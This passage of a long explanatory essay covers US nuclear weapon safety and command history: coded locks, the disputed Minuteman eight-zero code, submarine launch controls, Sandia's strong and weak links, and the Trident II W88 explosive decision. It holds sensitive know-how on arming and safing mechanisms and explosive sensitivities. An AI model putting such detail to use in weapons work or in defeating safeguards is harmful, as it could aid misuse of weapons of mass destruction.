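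The lock can also break. Wiesner reported general agreement that the equipment was simple enough not to reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. Stevens writes that in the field, the batteries and chargers that powered the PALs developed problems, and two Sandia engineers went to Europe to help fix them. Some officers strongly resented that civilians had forced the locks on them and that the equipment then proved unreliable. Their complaint was fair, but a unit can test and replace a battery, whereas only sampling revealed the jammed mechanism inside the W47.

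Wiesner's last concession to the services was that, if circumstances demanded it, the government could release the number to the American custodian with the unit in the field and restore the readiness that existed before the locks. A government would be most tempted to do this in a severe crisis. But Wiesner had listed unauthorized use under high tension among the dangers, and a custodian who already has the number can use the weapon without permission. The lock therefore only lets the leadership postpone the choice between assertive and delegative control until a crisis.

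The same difficulty continues after a war starts. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the President first authorizes any, and that the danger is worse after a limited first strike. It concludes that no command system can reconcile the flexibility needed to fight a war with the tight control needed to keep it limited.

### Minuteman and the eight zeros

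The Air Force kept Minuteman nuclear missiles in silos in the United States, with two-person crews in underground launch control centers. The first missiles went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the force grew to 1,000. Kennedy's memorandum did not cover them because it concerned only weapons for NATO. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the United States Department of Defense put off a decision on locks for the missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report.

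Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) that the missiles did get a lock with an eight-digit code, but that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the force, kept the code at 00000000. He said the command did this deliberately because it worried more about delays to an authorized launch than about an unauthorized one. Nextgov reports in *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) that Blair dated the practice from 1962 to 1977, and that the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether his account was true. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile.

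Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In its June 1973 revision of the Minuteman manual, the Air Force told crews that the eight code switches on the launch enable panel would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning the panel's switch to "enable", but none for entering a code first. By March 1978 the manual had a new step for inserting an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair says this was the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

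His best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, now declassified, which explains the change. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and it planned to make the heavier duty bearable by letting one crew member sleep during a shift. This weakened the two-person rule, so the command needed a technical barrier to replace it. Under a programme called Rivet Save, it removed the enabling code from the launch control centers (LCCs) and installed new panels. Crews would now receive the unlock code in the message that ordered the launch. The historians wrote that the command had to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability".

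Although these passages come from one side of the argument, Blair cites them by page and paragraph, and they are enough to establish that until 1977 a Minuteman crew did not need a code from outside to unlock its missiles. Whether 00000000 was itself the unlock code is less certain. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the zeros might have been only a resting position for the dials, with the real code stored elsewhere in the equipment. That would make the Air Force's denial narrowly true, but Blair, who had served on a Minuteman crew, insisted that the missiles would not accept a launch command unless the panel showed zeros. On either reading, the lock gave no protection against the crew, because the code was already in the room with them.

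Two parts of the popular story have weaker support. The documents that Blair quotes in 2015 do not show that anyone chose zeros to avoid delay, so that motive rests on his word. Kennedy's 1962 memorandum, which may be the order that the Air Force is supposed to have defied, did not apply to Minuteman. According to Nextgov, Blair made the milder charge that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's directive. Bellovin adds that the Minuteman device was a control on the missile, not a PAL inside the warhead. He was not particularly surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon worried that a malfunction would prevent a launch.

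Although the code was missing, the rules guarded against a single officer starting a war by requiring two people to be present. But Blair says that crew members had broken this rule for years by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force ignored it. If so, Rivet Save made Minuteman considerably safer against unauthorized launch, though the command adopted it to save money on staff.

Requiring an unlock code probably did little to hinder an authorized launch. Crews already had to wait for a launch order, and adding the code made the order only slightly longer. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) puts the whole order, including codes, at half the length of a tweet. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles today, a crew still enables the missile with a code before casting a "launch vote" to fire it. One of the command's officers compares the enabling step to cocking a pistol.

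Blair also writes in his 2020 article that military command posts have always held the authorization codes, and that under predelegation the unlock codes were dispersed widely through the armed forces too. A launch crew that received a properly formatted order would not know whether the President had approved it. The 1977 change therefore only moved the ability to launch from the crews to the command posts above them, not to the President.

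### Why the submarines had no locks

For decades the United States exempted its ballistic missile submarines from these arrangements. A submarine crew was not allowed to fire without an order, but it was physically able to fire without a code from shore.

The main argument for the exemption was that submarines might be unable to receive an unlock code. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged submarine is harder to reach than a silo. Submarines were the part of the force most likely to survive a surprise attack. Blair estimates that they could hold out for days, weeks or months, while the network that commands them would probably collapse within minutes or hours. A lock that depended on this network could have made their missiles useless when the country needed them. The dangers that had led to PALs in Europe were also much smaller at sea, because no ally had custody of the missiles,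 no army could overrun them, and a launch needed the cooperation of many people on board.

Most of this argument, though, concerns whether an order could reach the submarine, which a lock would not affect. If the communications network failed, no order would arrive, and the captain would have no right to fire, whether or not the missiles were locked. If an order did get through, it could have included the unlocking code. The exemption therefore made authorized launches more reliable only if a captain might legitimately fire without a message, as British captains may in some circumstances, or if the code was likely to be garbled in an otherwise readable order. It also required the country to trust each crew never to fire on its own or on a forged order.

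The Navy was the last service to adopt coded controls, completing the change in 1996 or 1997. The captain and the executive officer must agree that a launch order is valid, and they then need keys from safes on board. Nobody on the submarine knows the combination to some of these safes until it arrives as part of the launch order. In Bellovin's terms, this is a control on the launching system, not a lock inside the warhead, and it resembles the control that Minuteman crews received in 1977. The end of the Cold War probably made the change easier to accept. A surprise attack on the command network seemed much less likely, so the Navy gave up less by making its missiles depend on a message from shore.

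## Strong links and weak links, which separate safety from reliability

In 1969, while the services were still installing coded locks, engineers at Sandia developed what is now called enhanced nuclear detonation safety to better protect warheads against accidents. It puts a barrier around the parts that set off the warhead and guards the way through with *strong links*, switches that no accident is likely to operate. It also includes a *weak link*, a part that the warhead needs for firing and that fails early in a fire. This design is the best case for the view that good engineering can ease the always/never dilemma, because in a severe accident the weak link prevents detonation by disabling a warhead that nobody was counting on to work afterwards.

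### Why engineers stopped trusting the wiring

Many warheads of the 1950s relied on ordinary switches to keep electricity away from the detonators. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that many of these switches had small motors that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft. The crew supplied the voltage by flipping a control, but loose wires in a damaged aircraft or a bored crew member playing with the control could also supply it. Sensors that required the motion of a real flight were harder to trigger by mistake, but a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one that the crew drops on purpose.

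After several bomber accidents in the 1960s, Sandia set up a department to study how a weapon's parts behave in a wreck. According to Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, earlier designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart in an accident and that a short circuit to ground would leave a dud. The department's tests contradicted these assumptions and showed that some short circuits led to more dangerous faults.

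Stevens, who ran the department, writes that the plastic around every type of circuit board it tested would char under certain combinations of temperature and time. Current could then flow between circuits meant to be separate. The engineers filled a room with burned boards to show to Sandia's managers and visiting defense officials. They found a vulnerable board in the warhead for the Walleye, a guided bomb, when the factory had made only about five of the warheads. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the finished warheads, and engineers added fuses to the design.

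The department also tried to work out every way a weapon's circuits might fail. To avoid secrecy rules, it gave a contractor the wiring of an imaginary electric stove whose switching was roughly like an early warhead's. The first runs of the analysis on Sandia's fastest scientific computer suggested far more failure paths than anyone could examine.

So the engineers began asking whether a warhead would behave in a fire as they had predicted, rather than how it would behave. To make it predictable, they needed a few parts whose behaviour was so simple that nobody had to know the details of the fire. Sandia circulated the idea internally by the spring of 1970 and briefed the Department of Defense late that year.

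### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Isolation means keeping energy that could set off the warhead away from the parts that would respond to it, such as the detonators and the circuits that fire them. These parts sit in an "exclusion region" behind barriers, which Weaver describes as complete Faraday cages (closed conducting shells that keep out electricity). Every barrier leaks a little, so designers must also know how much stray energy the parts inside can tolerate.

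A perfect barrier would also keep out the firing signal. Designers therefore use incompatibility, which means choosing signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, Wolfgang (2012) says designers should not use a 440-volt, three-phase supply to unlock a warhead, because that is a common commercial voltage and a broken power cable might deliver it.

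Inoperability means that the warhead loses the ability to work in a severe enough accident. No barrier survives every fire, so some essential part has to fail permanently before the barrier does. Under Donnell's definition of "assured safety", isolation must last until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable.

Sandia applies the principles in layers. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, describes three safety subsystems, one for ordinary conditions and two for accidents, each of which should fail no more than once in a thousand. The government requires the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in ordinary conditions and below one in a million in any credible accident. Brewer says Sandia relies on the design and limited testing to assert that its weapons meet both limits.

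Brewer lists ways to make the subsystems fail independently, so that designers can multiply the three figures. The methods include different materials, different kinds of operating energy, physical separation and separate design teams. Other teams then look for connections that the designers missed.

### An authorized firing

Wolfgang follows the signals through a simplified missile warhead. After an authorized launch, they enter from the missile and reach an ordinary safety switch, which has to be on. They then reach two strong links, one after the other. Each is a mechanical switch that stays locked, blocking the arming signals, until it receives the correct pattern, a complicated one called the unique signal.

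The weak link comes next. In an undamaged warhead it is intact, so the warhead can arm and its fuze can fire the detonators at the right moment. If the weak link is missing or damaged, neither step can happen, even if both strong links have unlocked.

According to Weaver, the warhead contains no copy of the unique signal until the crew deliberately arms it, so a stray current cannot release a stored copy. A wrong signal, even a similar one, locks the strong link permanently in the safe position.

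Suppose the pattern had 24 pulses, each long or short. A random series of pulses would match it about once in 17 million tries (2²⁴), and the strong link would allow only one try. But damaged wiring doesn't produce random pulses. A loose wire knocking against metal might produce a steady on-and-off rhythm, so the pattern also has to be irregular.

Donnell describes the unique signal as an unambiguous indication of human intent. A rogue crew can also intend to fire a weapon, so the signal does not replace a coded lock.

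Once the crew has committed the weapon to its target, the "never" requirement becomes much looser. Brewer puts the maximum allowed probability of a premature detonation before final arming near the target at one in a thousand for a bomb and one in ten thousand for a missile warhead.

### A crash and then a fire

Now suppose a vehicle carrying the same warhead crashes and brings down a power line. Wolfgang assumes the crash damages the ordinary safety switch and lets current past it. The weak link is still intact, so the strong links have to prevent a detonation. The power line supplies plenty of energy but not the unique signal, so both strong links stay locked.

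If the vehicle's fuel then catches fire, the strong links will eventually get so hot that nobody can be sure they will stay locked. By then, the weak link should have melted and left the warhead permanently unable to fire. Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race" and compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel combination lock.

| Part | Authorized firing | Power line | Power line and fire |
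|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary switch | Lets signals through | Damaged, lets current through | Damaged, lets current through |
| Strong links | Unlock | Stay locked | Stay locked at first, then unreliable |
| Weak link | Intact | Intact | Fails before the strong links do |
| Result | Detonation | No detonation | No detonation, permanent dud |

The weak link's lower melting point helps only if both kinds of link are exposed to similar heat, which is a good reason to put them close together. Suppose, using invented temperatures, that the weak link fails at 200°C and the strong links become unreliable at 600°C. If a fire heats both by 20 degrees a minute, starting from 20°C, the weak link fails after 9 minutes and the strong links become unreliable after 29. But if the weak link is on the sheltered side of the warhead and warms by only 5 degrees a minute, it lasts 36 minutes, so for seven minutes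 the strong links are unreliable while the warhead can still work.

Putting parts close together also has a drawback, since a single blow may hit all of them. Separating two strong links can help them fail independently, but it makes the thermal race less predictable if one of them ends up far from the weak link. Designers have to meet both needs inside a small warhead.

### How the design eases the trade

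The military requires a warhead to keep its full reliability in normal environments, such as storage and ordinary operations, but only to stay safe in abnormal environments, such as crashes and fires. A designer can therefore let the weak link ruin the warhead in a fire without missing the reliability target.

Suppose that the warhead in the example never gets hotter than 80°C in normal use before an authorized firing. Its weak link fails at 200°C, which is 120 degrees above that maximum and 400 degrees below the temperature at which the strong links become unreliable. Designers could lower the weak link's failure temperature to 180°C, so that it fails sooner in a fire, without expecting more duds. They would have to choose between safety and reliability only if the gap between normal heat and accident heat were small.

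The line between normal and abnormal conditions is partly a matter of policy. Donnell says that each weapon's requirements, including the conditions it must withstand, are subject to negotiation during its development. Commanders may badly want to use a warhead that has been through a fire at an airfield under attack, but the weak link will have disabled it. When officials class such a fire as abnormal, they accept in advance that the warhead will be lost.

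Designers can also arrange the parts so that a fault that causes a dud does not let stray energy reach the detonators. Brewer recommends that the parts that keep a weapon safe and the parts that make it work not fail from the same causes. In his example, a strong link has a shutter that blocks stray electricity, and its other pieces can fail without affecting the shutter. If the motor that moves the shutter burns out, the shutter stays shut, and the warhead is a dud but stays safe. Brewer calls a feature like this passive because it is already in its safe state and doesn't have to do anything in an accident, unlike an air bag, which has to inflate.

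This separation avoids part of the conflict between series and parallel switches. Suppose the motor fails on command one time in a hundred, and the shutter fails to block stray current in one accident in a thousand. Adding a second complete switch in parallel would reduce duds to one in ten thousand, but it would also give stray current a second path and roughly double the chance of a leak, to two in a thousand. Adding a second motor to the same shutter would reduce duds just as much and leave the chance of a leak at one in a thousand. This assumes that the motors fail independently and that neither can run before the unique signal arrives.

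A spare motor cannot free a jammed shutter, however, just as it could not have freed the corroded safety wire in the W47. Both faults leave the warhead safe but unable to fire. Separating safety from reliability does much more to stop faults in the firing components from making the warhead unsafe than to stop faults in the safety devices from making it unreliable.

A government may also use safer weapons to keep its forces more ready. Weaver describes mid-1990s studies of whether the five recognized nuclear states should share safety methods. The studies favoured informal exchanges, but one possible risk was that safer designs would let an adversary make its weapons more ready or more reliable. That concern makes sense only if safety and readiness can improve together.

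### What the links still cost

Every strong link is one more part that has to work for the weapon to fire. If each of the two strong links failed to unlock on command one time in a thousand, they would add about 0.2 percentage points to the dud rate. A garbled unique signal would also cause a dud, because the strong link would lock permanently and the crew could not try again.

The one-in-a-thousand figure in that example is invented. Weaver, Wolfgang, Brewer and Donnell discuss how rarely the safety devices should fail to block energy, but none of them gives a rate at which a strong link fails to unlock when it should. Stevens reports that in the 1940s, when the country had material for only a few bombs, Los Alamos aimed for a whole weapon to fail less than once in 50,000 uses. In the early 1950s, when more weapons were available, a joint committee relaxed the goal to one in a hundred. An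 added dud rate of 0.2% would use up a fifth of that allowance, which is tolerable but not trivial. The way the links work makes it plausible that they reduce reliability only slightly, but these sources give no test results that demonstrate it.

Some forms of protection also add size and weight. Between 1968 and 1970, Sandia and Los Alamos worked on Project Crescent, a design study for a bomb that could survive extreme accidents. Stevens reports that the bomb would have had to be several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which he thought the Air Force would probably dislike. But most of that bulk came from a strong case meant to keep the ordinary explosive from detonating and scattering plutonium, a problem that later designers tackled with insensitive explosive. The project's electrical work was easier to use. It produced an early switch that responded to a train of pulses, along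 with new aircraft equipment to send them. Using the switch therefore meant adding equipment to the aircraft as well as changing the bomb.

### The services' resistance and the slow refit

The services had objected to extra safety switches well before the links existed. In 1958 Sandia proposed adding motion sensors to the Jupiter missile's warhead so that someone handling it on the ground could not easily set it off. The sensors would have closed the arming circuits as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. Stevens, who worked on the warhead, recalls that Army Captain Samuel Skemp objected that the sensors might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment at a critical moment.

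Sandia's engineers reversed the sensors so that they responded to the launch instead. This change in timing addressed much of Skemp's worry, which was reasonable. They also renamed the devices from "trajectory sensing" to "environmental sensing", partly to avoid suggesting that the sensors armed the weapon. An Air Force safety group endorsed the idea, but the Army never accepted that the sensors were necessary.

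Money caused other disputes. In the late 1950s Sandia designed a better control box for bombers because the existing one let a crew arm a bomb with two simple switch operations. The services at first declined to pay for it. When the defense official Carl Walske issued the one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million limits in 1968, he wrote that he understood they would not add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

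Weaver writes that almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some alteration to meet the new approach fully, and that both the Department of Defense and the weapons laboratories were reluctant to undertake such an expensive refit. The Department and the laboratories mostly introduced strong and weak links one weapon type at a time, as they designed new weapons and retired or modernized old ones. By 1990, about twenty years after Sandia first proposed the links, only half of the stockpile had them.

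Weaver gives two reasons why safety improvements took so long. Officials were overconfident because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, and they believed that added safety would reduce reliability. The W47 had given them reason to believe this, but its safety device was a poor guide to designs that separate safety from reliability. For many of the older weapons in those years, officials were probably weighing safety against the cost of a refit more than against reliability.

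In 1972, an Army safety committee reviewed Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down incoming warheads. It concluded that the Army's part of the firing system would not prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. Engineers corrected some of the faults, notably in the launch circuits of the Sprint missile, but could not correct them all before deployment. The Army therefore had to leave each warhead disconnected until the completed missile was about to go into its silo. Stevens acknowledges that this made operations harder. The Army gave up some readiness for safety, a trade-off that strong and weak links were supposed to ease.

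Cost still limits improvements. Weaver wrote in 2014 that the modernized B61-12 bomb would have new strong and weak links, but that officials had shelved more substantial safety changes because of their cost and development time. Stevens defends the principle behind such decisions. He argues that once two designs meet the agreed safety threshold, neither should get credit for being "safer", and officials should choose between them on cost, size, weight and similar grounds. This is a sensible way to control spending if the threshold is right and the designs really meet it.

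### The risk that remains

Stevens also writes that the public must realize that risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Donnell concedes that some aspects of the designs can never be as perfect as "assured safety" implies. These admissions are somewhat more credible because both men worked for the laboratory that invented the links. Confidence in the warheads' safety also has some outside support. According to Weaver, participants in a 2012 workshop run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads. They were more concerned about cost, command and control, and security.

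Some of the remaining risk comes from accidents that bypass the links. A strong link keeps electricity from reaching the detonators, but an impact or fire could set off the explosive directly. Even a one-point safe warhead may produce a nuclear yield if the explosive goes off at several points at once. Donnell wrote in 2011 that the government had set no design requirement for such multipoint detonations, although designers had to evaluate them.

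Weak links also do not cover every kind of accident. Weaver says that a typical system includes at least one weak link that responds to heat, while weak links that respond to impact or crushing are only encouraged. In a crash without a fire, a warhead that lacks these additional links must rely on its strong links and barriers.

Other accidents may be ones nobody has imagined. In 2008 a maintenance crew entered a Minuteman silo in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor and found that there had been a fire five days earlier. Weaver lists the causes as a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, poor air circulation, a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition, and a lot of duct tape on the missile's cables. The warhead was undamaged. Wolfgang argues that general principles may protect a weapon even in accidents that engineers have not thought of, and this fire illustrates why engineers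 cannot rely on a list of foreseen accidents.

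## The Trident II missile, which traded a safer explosive for range

Strong and weak links do not stop a crash or a nearby explosion from setting off a warhead's high explosive directly. Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely, because fire and impact rarely detonate it, but it releases less energy for its weight. In 1983 the US Navy chose conventional explosive for the W88, the new warhead for its Trident II submarine missile (also called the D5). With the safer explosive, the missile would have had less range, less explosive power or one fewer warhead.

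"Always" here includes military performance as well as working when ordered. A W88 with insensitive explosive might have been just as likely to detonate on command, but the Navy would have lost military performance. To a planner, that loss can look like a loss of reliability. If each warhead is 95% reliable, a missile with eight delivers 7.6 working warheads on average and a missile with seven delivers 6.65. Eight warheads would also deliver 6.65 if their reliability fell to about 83%. However, a planner with seven warheads can choose which target to leave out, but a planner with eight can't choose which ones will fail.

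### What the safer materials cost

According to Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, insensitive explosive has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so matching the energy takes about one and a half times the weight, and more space. But conventional explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while insensitive explosive has to hit at 1,200 to 1,300.

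Missile designers face a similar choice between propellants. High-energy propellant, known as class 1.1, can detonate. Composite propellant, known as class 1.3, is very hard, perhaps impossible, to detonate, but gives slightly less thrust for its weight.

| Material | Smallest charge that detonates it | Shock that detonates it | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional explosive | about 0.001 ounce | 20 kilobars | full energy |
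| Insensitive explosive | over 4 ounces | 90 kilobars | about two-thirds the energy per pound |
| Class 1.1 propellant | about 0.001 ounce | 30 kilobars | specific impulse 270 seconds |
| Class 1.3 propellant | over 350 ounces | no threshold established | specific impulse 260 seconds |

(Specific impulse measures how much push a rocket gets from each pound of propellant.) The safer propellant catches fire about as easily as the other, so it protects against an explosion but not a fire.

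Insensitive explosive can also affect a weapon's reliability. John Immele, who ran the nuclear weapons technology programme at Los Alamos, told a public hearing in 1994 that if the explosive cracks with age, the detonation sometimes fails to cross the crack. He called this a performance problem, not a safety one.

### Eight warheads around a rocket motor

The Navy wanted Trident II to destroy Soviet missile silos and underground command centres from waters far from the Soviet Union. Stanford University News Service, reporting a 1993 study by John Harvey and Stefan Michalowski, says this required heavier, more powerful warheads and a range of at least 4,100 nautical miles. The submarine's design was already fixed, so the missile had to fit its launch tubes. Designers made room for a third stage by running its motor up through the middle of the platform that carries the warheads, so the warheads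 stand in a ring around the motor instead of on top of it.

The third stage burns class 1.1 propellant, and the W88 contains conventional explosive. If a crane dropped a missile while loading it into a submarine and the third-stage motor detonated, fragments would strike the sides of the warheads, possibly at several points at once, and might set off their explosive. The most likely serious result would be plutonium scattered over the area. A nuclear yield would also be possible, because one-point safety does not cover explosions that start in several places.

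### The choice in 1983

Official policy already favoured the safer explosive. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee "strongly recommended" it for all future nuclear weapons. A 1983 understanding between the Departments of Defense and Energy called for it in new weapons unless design and operational requirements made the smaller, lighter kind necessary. Nuclear artillery shells had a good case for that exception because they had to fit in a gun barrel. Drell and colleagues say the D5 could have used either explosive.

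They give the price of using insensitive explosive as one of three reductions:

- keep eight warheads and full range, but reduce the yield of each warhead by a modest amount
- keep eight warheads and their yield, but lose perhaps 10% of the maximum range
- keep the range and yield, but carry seven warheads instead of eight

The last option gives a rough idea of the extra weight. If seven of the safer warheads could weigh no more than eight of the others, each was at most about 14% heavier (8 ÷ 7 = 1.14). That is much less than the 50% increase in the explosive itself, because the explosive is only one part of a warhead.

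Cutting a missile's range by 10% shrinks the area from which a submarine can hit its target by about 19%, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. If the target is far inland, the submarine loses an even larger share of its patrol area, because the flight over land uses up a fixed part of the range. A smaller patrol area is easier for an enemy to search, so longer range also helped the submarines survive.

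The Navy chose conventional explosive to keep the full range with eight W88s. It also judged the safety benefit almost insignificant, because it handled and deployed its missiles away from the public. Naval Gazing (2023), a hobbyist's blog, claims that the Navy preferred Los Alamos's warhead design to Livermore's mainly because Los Alamos was willing to use the lighter explosive. This is plausible, but the blog is weak evidence for it.

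### The Drell panel

In early 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress they were worried about the safety of some warheads, and the *Washington Post* ran a series of articles on the subject that May. The House Armed Services Committee asked the physicists John Foster, Charles Townes and Sidney Drell of Stanford to investigate. Drell chaired the panel, which reported in December.

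New computer models gave reason to reopen decisions like the one on the W88. Until about 1987, designers simulated accidental explosions in two dimensions. Three-dimensional calculations then showed that some earlier results were misleading, and that an unintended nuclear detonation was a greater risk for some warheads than anyone had believed. At the start of 1990, only a quarter of the stockpile contained insensitive explosive.

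The panel paid particular attention to plutonium, for which the government had no numerical safety standard. If a warhead's explosive detonates, it turns the plutonium into fine particles that people can inhale, and could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre if the explosive only burns. Published estimates for cleaning up the larger area started at about half a billion dollars.

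*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report, says that maximum safety and maximum military effectiveness are "often somewhat at odds", and that Cold War programmes had given priority to yield, payload and range. Two of the three members of the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the stockpile, came from the Defense Department, so the report proposed that the Energy Department's member chair the council on safety questions.

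For bombs and cruise missiles carried on aircraft, the panel recommended insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits, which are plutonium cores in a metal shell designed to contain the plutonium if it melts in a fuel fire. For ballistic missiles, it asked for an immediate policy review, with Trident II as a special case. Production of W88 warheads had stopped because the factory that made their pits had shut down. The panel asked whether to resume production with the existing design or use the pause to redesign, with class 1.3 propellant in the third stage and insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit in the warhead. It left the question open because it thought the government first needed better data on the risk, cost and delay.

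Changing the propellant would reduce the missile's range less than the other half of the redesign. The panel estimated a loss of 100 to 150 nautical miles, less than 4% of maximum range. Harvey and Michalowski calculated that this would shrink the submarines' patrol area by 8 to 13%, and that removing one warhead from each missile would recover all the lost range.

The START II treaty would probably have removed four of the eight warheads on each missile, and the panel noted that a safer D5 with a reduced load could fly farther than the existing one with a full load. Safety and range therefore conflicted only while the Navy insisted on eight warheads. *Nuclear weapons safety* (Harvey and Michalowski, 1994) concluded that a redesign would have minor operational effects but would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests.

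### Cheaper ways to lower the risk

The Navy changed its loading procedure soon after the panel reported. According to Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1991), crews now put the missile into its launch tube before attaching the warheads. If the propellant detonates while a crane is lowering the missile, there are no warheads on it to set off. Mello quotes Drell as saying that this left "no worry" about a dockside warhead explosion. The loaded submarine still carries warheads beside a detonable motor, but the new procedure removes the accident that had most worried the panel, without reducing the missile's range.

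Kidder pointed out that the panel had largely overlooked the W76, an older Trident warhead that had the same weakness and was in service in far larger numbers. He suggested fitting the D5 with fewer, safer warheads, such as the W87 from the Air Force's MX missile. He estimated that replacing all the Trident and Minuteman warheads that lacked insensitive explosive would take 10 to 20 nuclear tests.

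He also wanted the government to reconsider its rule that a warhead must be one-point safe without mechanical help. A mechanical safing device could prevent a nuclear yield even if the explosive went off at many points. But it would not stop the explosive from scattering plutonium, and it might jam, as the W47's had.

Greg Mello opposed any redesign. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), written for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, he argued that new warheads would be less reliable unless the United States tested them, and that testing would damage efforts to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Building thousands of new warheads would also expose workers to plutonium and other hazards. He thought these dangers probably outweighed the accidents that the redesign would prevent. Mello rejected nuclear deterrence altogether and suspected the laboratories of using safety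 to protect their budgets, but his argument about the risks of a redesign does not depend on either view.

Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel estimated that a worst-case explosion of ten W88 warheads at the Trident base near Seattle might cause about 1,000 cancer deaths. They assumed, for the sake of argument, a 0.1% chance of this each year, or one expected death a year. On those figures, insensitive explosive would cost something like $100 million for each death avoided, compared with about $400,000 for each life saved by kidney dialysis.

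The 0.1% is a guess, and *Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident*, a summary of the Stanford work, says nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a serious accident. But Mello's conclusion holds even if the guess is far off. If the redesign costs $3 billion and the warheads serve for 30 years, it would have to save 7,500 lives to match dialysis in cost per life saved. That means preventing one 1,000-death accident every four years.

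Such an accident could do harm beyond cancer deaths. Harvey and Michalowski thought public anger could end the Trident programme, so designing the weapon for maximum performance might leave the country with no submarine missiles at all. At 0.1% a year, the chance of an accident over 30 years is about 3%, so spending $3 billion to prevent it makes sense only if the accident would cost more than $100 billion. Losing the whole Trident force might well cost that much. But if separate loading makes the accident ten times less likely, the accident would have to cost more than $1 trillion to justify the spending. The case for redesign was reasonable in 1990 but much weaker once the Navy had changed its procedure.

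### What the government decided

In March 1992 the defense official Robert Barker told the Senate that the services had reviewed all their nuclear ballistic missiles and found too little evidence to justify changing the warheads or propellants. In May 1993 John Deutch, another senior defense official, said that insensitive explosive for the W88 was not worth its cost of more than $3 billion. Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, said there would be "no gain in safety".

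Deutch's position is easier to defend. An explosive that withstands a much harder blow must offer some protection in any accident that separate loading does not prevent, even if that protection is not worth $3 billion.

The end of nuclear testing in 1992 made a redesign much harder. Drell himself came to oppose changing the nuclear parts of existing warheads under a test ban. According to Mello, Drell and Bob Peurifoy proposed other remedies in case the Trident warheads proved unsafe in explosions that began at several points. The Navy could put a blast shield around the third-stage motor, switch to the safer propellant, or remove the third stage and carry four warheads over the same range. Each would reduce range or payload, but none would need a nuclear test.

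### The explosives in current warheads

The W88 still uses conventional explosive. An upgrade begun in 2012 was meant to replace its arming and firing equipment and add lightning protection. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Nuclear Weapons Council expanded the work in 2015 to include a "refresh" of the conventional explosive. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, announced the last upgraded W88 in December 2025 (NNSA 2025). Replacing the old explosive with new explosive of the same kind kept the warhead close to the design the United States had tested. Switching to insensitive explosive would have meant redesigning the first stage without a nuclear test.

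The Air Force's next warhead, the W87-1, will go on the new Sentinel missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) describes it as a modification of the W87, which Kidder gave his top safety grade in 1991 for its insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pit. The W87-1 will presumably keep the insensitive explosive. Its designers can start from a tested warhead that already has it, but the Navy could not do so without replacing the W88.

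The Navy may get a similar opportunity with the W93, which NNSA expects to start producing in the early to mid-2030s. Spivey (2025), in *Full ahead for the W93*, writes that the warhead will use a design based on previously tested nuclear components and a new reentry body, the cone that carries the warhead to its target. Neither Spivey nor NNSA names the explosive. A new reentry body could give designers more room for insensitive explosive, but the warhead will initially fly from the existing Ohio-class submarines, so the launch tubes will still limit the missile's size.

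## Launch orders that survive the loss of leaders: Eisenhower, British submarines and Perimeter

A working missile is useless if nobody can order it to fire. Under assertive control, only the political leadership can make the weapons usable, so an enemy can try decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their links to the forces, instead of having to find and destroy hundreds of missiles. Tighter control by the leaders makes such an attack more effective.

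Three governments prepared for the loss of their leaders. The United States gave senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, Britain gave its submarine captains sealed letters of instruction, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending a launch order after its leaders were dead.

### Why a line of succession is not enough

During the Cold War, American officials commissioned top-secret studies of how well their command system would survive an attack. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) reports that every study that has since become known concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. A missile from a Soviet submarine off the coast could reach Washington in about six minutes, perhaps before anyone could warn the president.

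If an American president dies, succession passes by law to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the senior senator of the majority party and the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these successors would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and one attack could kill many of them.

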